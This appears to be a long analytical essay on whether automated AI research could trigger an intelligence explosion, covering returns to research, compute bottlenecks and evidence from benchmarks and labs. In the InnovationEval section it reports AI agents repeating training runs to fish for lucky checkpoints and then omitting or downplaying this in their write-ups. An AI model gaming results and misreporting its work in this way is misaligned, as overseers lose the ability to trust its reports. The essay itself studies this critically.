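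A limit on how many researchers can usefully contribute makes the thesis more important to the argument for an intelligence explosion. Once N reaches that limit, progress has to come from better researchers, faster ones or better tools for coordinating them. A better researcher may need three rounds of experiments where a weaker one needs ten, and so avoid some of the waiting that adding researchers can't remove. Trammell lists growing intelligence among the ways AI could speed up research without adding simulated researchers.

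Yudkowsky describes an extreme version of poor returns to numbers as part of a scenario he calls an "intelligence fizzle". In it, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one, so a million copies might do perhaps fifteen times as much. The scenario also assumes poor returns to attempts to improve intelligence, but this is a separate assumption, since a very low λ doesn't imply a very low μ.

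### Copies of one engineer

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's *Rebooting the Singularity* has a parameter, gamma, for how the number of AI researchers rises with effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. The paper sets gamma to 1, so doubling effective compute is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. If gamma were 0.5, doubling the number of researchers would take four times the effective compute.

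Kirk-Giannini defends this value with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented engineer at a leading AI company. The company can either copy Ava or hire the same number of other engineers. The copies bring no new ideas, training or background, but they can retrain and think of new things. Hiring draws on a fixed pool of talent, so the more people the company hires, the weaker the average recruit becomes. Kirk-Giannini accepts that the definition of gamma does not make it 1, but is confident that it is about 1.

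One critic grants that a couple of extra Avas would raise output roughly in proportion, but expects diminishing returns after that. A company staffed only by Avas would have all of Ava's biases and blind spots, and scientific progress often comes from collaboration and fierce disagreement between people who think differently. The critic also doubts that five copies of ChatGPT would produce ideas five times as good for a research project.

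The worry about blind spots is serious. Suppose each of ten researchers has an even chance of overlooking the idea a project needs. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten overlook it is about one in a thousand. If they are copies with identical blind spots, it is still one in two. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers the similarity of AI copies a severe limitation today, but expects developers to overcome it eventually because neural networks are much easier to modify than brains.

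Kirk-Giannini is right that hiring has a drawback that copying avoids. In the earlier example, falling quality made a λ of 0.7 look like 0.5, so data on human research could understate the returns to copying. But blind spots could make the data overstate them, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. In the equation behind the last table, gamma would play the same role as the percentage in the first column. An explosion would therefore require a gamma above 0.83, so "about 1" would have to be quite accurate.

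The critic also argues that AI systems need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy. Kirk-Giannini answers that copies of a researcher would work on many tasks in parallel, while accuracy concerns how well a system does one task. This is a good defence of gamma as a measure of researcher numbers, but it leaves open how quickly extra computing power makes each researcher better and how much more a better researcher achieves. Even if we could copy Ava perfectly, we wouldn't learn what someone much more able could do.

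### How much more does a better researcher achieve?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much the capability of AI researchers matters relative to their number. They assume that effective AI labour is the number of AI researchers multiplied by a power of their capability. They also call this exponent gamma, but it differs from the gamma in *Rebooting the Singularity* and corresponds to μ/λ in the equation N^λ × q^μ. They estimate that the exponent is between 0.15 and 0.3 on their version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of AI capability. At those values, switching to a model that scores one point higher increases effective labour by the same amount as running 16% to 35% more copies of the old model.

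These figures come from research on the extent to which extra computation during training can replace computation when the model runs. Cunningham and colleagues warn that they had to combine two studies with different tasks and generations of models. The estimate also assumes that enough copies can always replace a better model. Tadepalli makes a similar assumption about any single task, but he rejects it for AI research as a whole.

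The effect on total research effort also depends on how much a company spends on AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point of capability to raise research effort by about 15%. If half of all research spending went to running AI researchers, an extra point would raise research effort by only about 7.5% to 15% through this channel.

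Better researchers may also choose better experiments, which saves a different resource. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tried to measure this ability separately from programming skill. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and their benchmark covers the last two. The AI under test describes each experiment in words, and the same coding agent carries it out. Each run uses one chip, performs one experiment at a time, and is limited to 40 hours of computing and 120 hours overall. The number of researchers therefore stays fixed while their quality varies, a comparison that past data on growing fields can't provide.

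Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. A model has a multiplier of 2 if it reaches a given result with half the computing time that the best human attempt needed. Across the 20 AI models tested, the multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, though the 95% confidence interval for Opus runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier for frontier models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

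The quality of the final results rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both findings can be true if an expert makes most of the progress early and then spends many hours on small improvements, because a model that is only slightly better can then match the expert's final result long before time runs out. Savings in computing time are therefore a better measure of how much faster research could go than of how much better its results would be.

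More thinking can partly make up for lower-quality thinking, at least between models that are fairly close in ability. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier rose as it used more computation to reason about its experiments. In the most thorough setting, where it had to keep thinking while experiments ran, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from Opus 5.5's, but it cost 42% more to run.

The tasks are also easier to score than much real AI research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from two models on four tasks, the models' multipliers roughly halved, although with so few tasks the drops were not statistically significant. They also classified 540 solutions chosen by AI researchers and found none with a genuinely new component. The human experts' solutions had none either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

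### Research judgement in forecasts

The relation between taste and general capability is the closest thing here to a measurement of the returns to smarter researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn find that, since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with every 15.7 points before. They then add this effect to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, treating better taste as extra computing power for experiments. In a fully automated laboratory, progress would sustain itself if the exchange rate between quality and quantity were above about 0.21, which is within the estimated range of 0.15 to 0.3. If a third of research spending still went to humans, the exchange rate would have to be in the upper half of that range, and even a rate that high wouldn't be enough once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

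AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will automate all coding and when it will become superintelligent. It treats research taste separately from the number of AI researchers, and its forecast for the period after AI automates coding depends heavily on how quickly taste improves. The model allows for a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of the speed of AI research take less time than the last. Of the forecasting models discussed here, the *AI Futures Model* comes closest to the proportionality thesis, because this acceleration comes from better researchers rather than more of them.

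Before TasteVal, forecasters had to rely on expert judgement to set the rate at which taste improves. One set of assumptions, from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, implied that taste doubles about every 8 points on the capabilities index. When Jaffe and Sherburn used 4.6 points instead, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

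However, the 95% confidence interval for their estimate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, so the data don't rule out Kokotajlo's earlier figure. The calculation also assumes that the recent trend continues and that AI improves as quickly at choosing which problems to work on as at designing experiments. TasteVal gives every researcher the problem in advance, so it can't test the second assumption.

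## Are the measured returns to AI research high enough?

The measured returns to AI research are close to the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but the estimates are too rough to show whether they are above or below it. If AI did all the research, software progress would accelerate as long as r, the returns to research, was above 1. Most central estimates for AI software are between about 1 and 2. They may fall below 1 if researchers also need more and more computing power for their experiments.

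### Why falling research productivity does not rule out an explosion

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence that they are. The paper defines research productivity as a technology's percentage growth divided by the number of researchers working on it, which it estimates from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but sustaining that growth took eighteen times as much research effort by the end, so each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much growth as in 1971. Other ways of counting the industry's spending give a fall in research productivity of between eightfold and 26-fold.

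Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields, medicine and the US economy as a whole. Clancy, in an OECD review also called *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, reports considerable consensus about what the data show.

Thorstad uses the eighteenfold fall to argue against an intelligence explosion. Chip companies kept Moore's law going only by putting ever more labour and capital into research, which he calls unsustainable.

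Yet the same figures give an r of about 5, far above the threshold. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled just over four times. Growth didn't accelerate, because better chips did not supply more chip designers. Companies had to hire them, and research effort grew by only about 7% a year.

Thorstad is right that companies can't keep multiplying their human researchers in this way. But in an intelligence explosion, AI supplies the researchers, so the question is whether their number grows faster than the difficulty of the work. The table's example assumes that AI does all the research and that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software quality. In both cases λ is 1, with β = 0.5 when r = 2 and β = 2 when r = 0.5.

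| Software quality | AI researchers | Growth per 100 researchers (r = 2) | Total growth per year (r = 2) | Total growth per year (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 400 | 5% | 20% | 2.5% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 2.5% | 40% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 100% | 0.1% |

When r is 2, research productivity falls tenfold, but growth becomes ten times as fast because there are a hundred times as many researchers. When r is 0.5, productivity falls ten-thousandfold and growth slows toward zero. A fall in productivity therefore shows that β is above zero, but to find r we need to compare the fall with the rise in research effort.

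The r of 5 for chips doesn't apply to AI software. It is also based on spending on both equipment and people, so Forethought reduces it to about 3 for human thinking alone, assuming that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research.

### Estimates of r for AI software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares four ways of estimating r. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research effort, as in the calculation for chips. The second fits a straight line to the logarithms of the data. The other two use models with random fluctuations, because progress is often uneven. The efficiency of the chess program Stockfish, for example, jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. One of these models needs plenty of data, while the other, a Bayesian method, combines limited data with prior assumptions about which values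 are plausible.

Forethought lists several results from Epoch AI. For the efficiency of training image-recognition systems on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, r is about 1.4. For the efficiency of running other kinds of software, it is 0.8 in computer chess, 1.1 in linear programming (a common optimisation method) and 3.5 in problem-solving programs. Only the ImageNet result is about training AI models, and the others vary so widely that it would be risky to rely on any one field.

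Most of these figures measure how much less computing power a program needs for the same job. Research also produces systems that can do new jobs, which is a reason to raise the estimate, but limited computing power for experiments is a reason to lower it. After adjusting for both, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden put r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Eth and Davidson reviewed the evidence the same year and considered 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range, also allowing for limits on experiments. Both reports draw heavily on Epoch AI's 2024 estimates, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

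Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates of the returns to AI research in two ways. They first measured research effort by the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, and compared it with existing estimates of software progress using the Bayesian method. Their central values run from about 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

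Their second method uses OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. Ho and Whitfill give computing power two-thirds of the weight because they estimate that it makes up about that share of research spending. On these figures, r is about 0.96.

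In a similar 2026 calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, which makes r exactly 1.

| Source | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, as listed by Forethought | Efficiency of training on ImageNet | 1.4 | not given |
| Forethought (Davidson and Houlden) | Epoch AI's figures, adjusted by judgement | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
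| Eth and Davidson | Review of the evidence | not given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Published papers in language modelling | 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Published papers in the other two fields | 1.2 or more | 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | not given |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Growth rates at leading AI companies | 1 | not given |

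Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculated what published estimates would imply if they still held after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. If software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months and nothing else limits it, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

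The λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, since it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, though they hope the data still give a reasonable estimate of r, the ratio between λ and β. But the speed of the explosion depends on λ as well as r. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, progress would take about three years to become ten times as fast. Software would also have to become about a million times as efficient by then, compared with a few hundred times in the original calculation.

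### How good are the data?

Nobody has a good measure of research effort. Counting papers on language models leaves out work in other fields that the models rely on. For example, most language models use "residual connections", which let information skip past some of a network's layers and owe a lot to earlier work in computer vision. Counting OpenAI's staff leaves out the academic research that the company builds on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the estimated growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r.

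Bloom and colleagues had a similar problem with lighting. The price of light has fallen for centuries, but they couldn't construct a single measure of the research behind it, which includes work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

Erdil and colleagues found that researchers often can't tell from the data which measure of effort is best. In many cases, no measure predicts progress significantly better than a model in which effort has no effect. This is probably because effort and progress have both risen so smoothly that a simple upward trend fits just as well, not because research makes no difference.

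The output side has problems too. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. Estimates of that average also vary a great deal. The table uses the ones that Cunningham and colleagues list, and shows what r would be in each case if research effort tripled every year. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.)

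| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

The gap between small and large models suggests that the effects of better algorithms and greater computing power are hard to separate. The transformer, the design behind most language models, improves performance much more in large models than in small ones. Researchers usually count this gain as software progress, but most of it required more chips. Chan and colleagues conclude that this confounding biases estimates of r upwards. In a software explosion the stock of chips would stay roughly fixed, so algorithms that help only at larger scales would be of little use.

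Cunningham and colleagues suggest in reply that developers may have discovered algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, developers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at the current scale. Nobody knows how many such algorithms there are.

Some errors probably go the other way. Most estimates of r leave out improvements that developers make after pretraining, including better ways for a model to use tools. Nobody can state the net effect of these errors with much confidence.

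Small errors in r can change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a 15% rise in research effort per point of capability, assuming that r is 1. They estimate from productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff that the actual rise since early 2025 has been at most about 9% per point, which is too low. But if r were 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would be about 8%, and a 9% rise would be enough.

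### Forethought's odds and a contrary reading

In March 2025, Forethought estimated a roughly 50% chance that feedback from software alone could sustain accelerating progress. This was a judgement based on evidence that put r at around 1 or slightly higher, and it left out anything people might do to slow AI down. Forethought gave higher odds when it included more feedback loops, with about 75% for software and chip design together, and about 90% if AI and robots also built the chips.

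Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) responds to forecasts that AI will make the world economy grow by 30% a year or more. Those forecasts combine two feedback loops. In one, the economy uses its output to make more machines and AI workers. In the other, more researchers improve technology, with an r of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole. Growth can explode if the first loop contributes more than 0.68, which brings the total above 1.

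The essay argues that even the 0.32 is likely to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough, because each extra worker adds less as workers become more abundant. It also argues that rapid growth in one industry may not spread to others. For example, a pizzeria could reinvest its profits and keep getting better at making pizza, but people would eventually want hamburgers instead, and ideas about pizza may not help anyone make them.

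These doubts about the economy are reasonable, but they are weaker as objections to a software explosion, because an AI company that uses its own systems for research doesn't need customers to want ever more of the same product. The essay allows that the argument from growing numbers of AI researchers might work for research output, and it predicts an intelligence explosion that speeds up science. It mainly disputes how much of this would show up in economic growth.

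The essay's warning about extrapolation applies to AI software. An r measured while companies employ thousands of researchers may not hold when they have the equivalent of millions. Forethought agrees that r must eventually fall below 1, so the disagreement is about when. Davidson and Houlden guess that once AI has automated AI research, software could still become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient before reaching its limits. Even if they are right, r could fall below 1 long before software reaches those limits.

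### Could a shortage of computing power stop the explosion?

AI systems that do research need chips both to think and to run experiments. If thinking and experiments are substitutes, a company can make up for a shortage of experiments with more thinking, for example by choosing its experiments more carefully. If they are complements, extra thinking helps little without more experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how strongly companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

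In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what this means when the supply of chips is fixed and AI can replace human researchers.

- If σ is above 1, growth explodes when λ is greater than β, which is the usual condition that r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ counts only in proportion to labour's share of research, so r must be higher. With labour's share at one third, r must be above 3.
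- If σ is below 1, research effort hits a maximum however many AI researchers there are. Growth explodes only if β is negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ using only 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, their pay, the rental price of chips and the amount of computing power used for research. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, σ is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing.

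The first version of the model uses computing power itself as the input, and its estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes computing power and researchers strong substitutes. The second version instead uses the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, and its estimate is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

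The two versions disagree because the price of computing fell while the largest models grew. If the price halves but a full-size experiment needs eight times as much computing power, each experiment costs four times as much. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. The first version uses the price of computing, which was falling, so the growing share suggests that companies were substituting computing for staff. The second uses the cost of a full-size experiment, which was rising compared with the cost of staff, so companies presumably couldn't use staff to replace the computing they needed.

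Neither result is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first version, but if it were correct, adding the size of the largest models to the analysis should not have changed the answer. The second version depends heavily on the assumption that research always used a third as much computing power as training, which keeps the number of full-size experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu admit that the estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed.

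Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. That looks very different from Whitfill and Wu's ratio. An error in the level of their ratio would not affect their estimates of σ if the ratio had stayed the same over time, but nobody has shown that it did.

### How much would the brake slow progress?

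Evidence from outside AI suggests that research equipment and labour are complements. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated that σ between the two is 0.7 to 0.8 in the United States. Even if they are complements, AI could speed up research considerably before a shortage of equipment stopped further gains. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates that if σ is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast.

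The table shows the greatest possible speed-up for three values of σ, assuming that doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Greatest speed-up if computing is half of research spending | Greatest speed-up if it is two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 5 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 3 times |

At 32 times the current pace, ten years of progress would take less than four months. But the pace would not last, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort could no longer rise. If β is 0.5, progress would have slowed to its original pace by the time software had become about a thousand times as efficient. Whether this large burst of progress produced superintelligence would depend on how much a thousandfold gain in efficiency could increase intelligence.

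The history of AI research gives some reason to doubt the lowest figures in the table. The ratio of computing power to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude, and if the two were strong complements, a shortage of one should already have nearly stopped progress. This argument is less convincing if the scarce input is full-size experiments, because those experiments have also grown.

Ho and Whitfill considered the case between substitutes and complements, where σ is 1. If two-thirds of research effort depends on computing power, r falls to a third of its measured value when the supply of chips is fixed. The estimate for language models then drops from 1.9 to about 0.6, and all their other central estimates also fall below 1. Only the top of the range for language models, 1.07, stays above 1.

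Researchers had not settled the question by late 2026. Cunningham and colleagues, whose co-authors include both Whitfill and Wu, describe the pair's findings as inconclusive. Chan and colleagues say the limited data count against a software explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, but they say it is unclear whether experiments have to. Experiments may not need to grow that much, because researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones.

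Better prediction could make computing power less of a limit on research. If a company can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. Whitfill and Wu treat the ability to learn from smaller experiments as fixed, but AI researchers might improve it. TasteVal found encouraging savings in computing time, but its tasks used a single chip, so they don't show whether AI could make similar savings in experiments that now require thousands of chips.

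### What would an r above 1 show?

If r is above 1 when the supply of chips is held fixed, software progress could accelerate once AI does all the research. The acceleration would last only as long as r stayed above 1, and estimates based on past data cannot guarantee that.

A high enough r would not show that the proportionality thesis is true, because r mostly measures how efficiently software uses computing power, and greater efficiency may only let us run more copies of the same AI researcher. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

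An r below 1 would not refute the thesis either. The same computing power might achieve far more when spent on more intelligent AI researchers than on extra copies of existing ones, in which case the usual estimates of r are too low. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, and if so, measuring progress by intelligence would lower r.

How much lower r is depends on the scale. Suppose algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple in a year, so that r is 1. On the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, this adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the score rises from 100 to 107, calculating r from the score instead of efficiency gives only 0.06. Exponentiating the scores first gives 6.5.

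A threshold of 1 makes sense for efficiency, but the threshold for intelligence depends on how much more research a smarter AI can do, which r doesn't measure.

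## Do AI systems that now do AI research show compounding gains?

AI systems now do much of the work of AI research, but nobody has shown that their gains compound in the way the proportionality thesis requires. AI progress has sped up by some measures, but extra chips, spending and a backlog of human research could have caused this. Most of the evidence also concerns how much work AI does, or how quickly, rather than how good a successor it can design.

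A direct test would give successive models of known capability the same starting code, chips and time, with no human help, and measure the best AI system or training method that each one designed. Suppose the models scored 100, 120 and 144 for intelligence on a suitable scale. If their designs scored 80, 96 and 115, design ability would have risen by 20% with each 20% rise in intelligence, as the thesis requires. Design scores of 80, 88 and 97 would mean a rise of only 10% each time. The problem would also have to be new to every model, because a later model's training data might include the answer.

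### Epoch AI's test of invention

The closest test so far is Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* In it, AI agents try to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers recently published and that the agents have never seen.

The human method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). When developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on code or mathematics, it usually gets only a score for each attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, points out that a failed attempt often comes with an explanation, such as an error message. SDPO lets the model learn from that text without a stronger model as its teacher.

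Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 the same task, without internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on a GPU, the type of chip that AI companies use for training, and spent thousands of dollars' worth of it. The agents had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results until they beat a strong existing method or gave up.

On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times and excluded gains from exploiting chance, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Epoch AI put Fable 5's gain at 2%, effectively no improvement.

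Both agents exploited chance by repeating nearly identical training runs. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will, on average, score about 1.5 points above the method's mean. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. This is a serious problem for recursive self-improvement, because a company that accepted such results would build its next system on gains that didn't exist.

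Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better but still fell short of SDPO. Their results are hard to interpret because the SDPO paper was probably in both models' training data. Astra, which scored highest, partly rebuilt SDPO and searched the starting code for its name. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Their higher scores could therefore reflect memory of the paper, skill at carrying out a known idea or a greater ability to invent. When Epoch AI gave the older Fable 5 the paper's text, the model still failed to match the original result, so coming up with ideas isn't the only difficulty.

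InnovationEval directly measures design ability, but not yet how fast that ability rises with intelligence. The two models that hadn't seen the answer come from different companies and are not successive generations. Sol scored 15% and Fable 5 scored 2%, but the ratio between them means little because Fable 5's score is indistinguishable from zero. Owen and Bye think recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have, and they plan to repeat the test.

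### Open-ended research and a test of speed

Epoch AI's agents had a score to improve, but researchers often have to decide for themselves what counts as a good result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the work's original authors rejected both results.

The engineering shows that AI can supply labour. The rejections suggest weak research judgement, which is part of design ability, though two cases can't show whether that judgement is improving. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that most evaluations cover narrow tasks where success is easy to check, so agents can do well on them without being close to automating research.

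METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closer to comparing successive models under equal conditions. Researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5, and everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

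This is good evidence about speed but much weaker evidence about design ability, because people supplied some of the judgement and the work produced a faster script rather than a system that was better at design. Saving nearly half the time also doesn't necessarily make the final result much better. In TasteVal, savings in computing time grew much faster than the quality of the results.

### What the companies report

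The companies' own figures mostly measure labour. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research* (Linford, 2026) reports that coding agents at OpenAI do 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday.

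These numbers imply smaller gains in research speed. If people would otherwise have done the 26%, handing it over lets the same staff complete about 1.35 times as much work. If an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's, OpenAI's agents make its workforce 4.1 times as large. If λ, the allowance for duplicated effort, is 0.5, that larger workforce would only double the pace of progress.

Chan and colleagues also cite evidence on how well AI systems do research. In some situations, AI systems predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

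In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

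In an interview a few weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, using the term to mean AI that helps build its successors. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. If AI doubled the amount of useful research while new ideas became twice as hard to find, progress would continue at its old pace, with AI still a major factor in it. The steady index is evidence about the speed of progress, and the interview is mainly evidence that AI labour has become important. To provide evidence about the thesis, DeepMind would need to compare what different models can design.

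Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining only if AI can produce it without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. The leading companies have kept increasing both, so their records can't show how much of any acceleration came from AI systems getting better at research and how much came from the added labour and compute.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

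The most striking sign of acceleration is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and is measured before reinforcement learning and other later training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". We take the natural logarithm of that probability and drop the minus sign, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 25% gives 1.39. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the text.

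The table uses figures from Pachocki, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the probability a model would assign to each correct token if it assigned them all the same probability.

| Model or level | Loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
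| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss data for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one year at the later rate.

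Under standard scaling laws, we would expect a slowdown instead, because each tenfold increase in computing power usually reduces loss by less than the one before. So something changed in 2026. But loss measures the quality of the systems that OpenAI's people, AI agents and chips produced together. We can use it to assess design ability only if we can work out how much of the improvement came from more capable AI designers.

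### Other explanations for the faster fall

OpenAI may instead have caught up on work it had put off. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that the change came at about the same time as a model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during the previous two years, so it had spare computing power to use once it solved the problem.

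Suppose that ordinary research could have lowered loss by 0.05 a year, but OpenAI left two years of those gains unused and then applied them all within eight months. Loss would have stayed flat and then fallen by 0.15 a year, very close to what METR found, even though no researcher had become faster or better. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the explanation that any alternative must improve on.

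The earlier part of the record fits this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But he thinks the new data should make us more confident that AI progress is accelerating.

Raschka would like to see how much computing power went into each model, which OpenAI's data don't include. The mix of training data may matter too. The test uses OpenAI's own code, so adding more code to the training data could reduce the measured loss without making the model much better at anything else.

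As with estimates of r, some of the apparent gains from better algorithms may depend on extra chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the resulting error to be small if companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, as he guesses they do.

Part of the change could come from how loss was measured. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the data may not account for OpenAI's switch to a new way of dividing text into tokens after GPT-4. If the new method used 10% fewer tokens for the same code, an equally good model's loss per token would rise from 0.91 to about 1.01. That would hide more progress than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and make the graph look too flat before 2026, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall afterwards. Ord also worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz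 doubts it.

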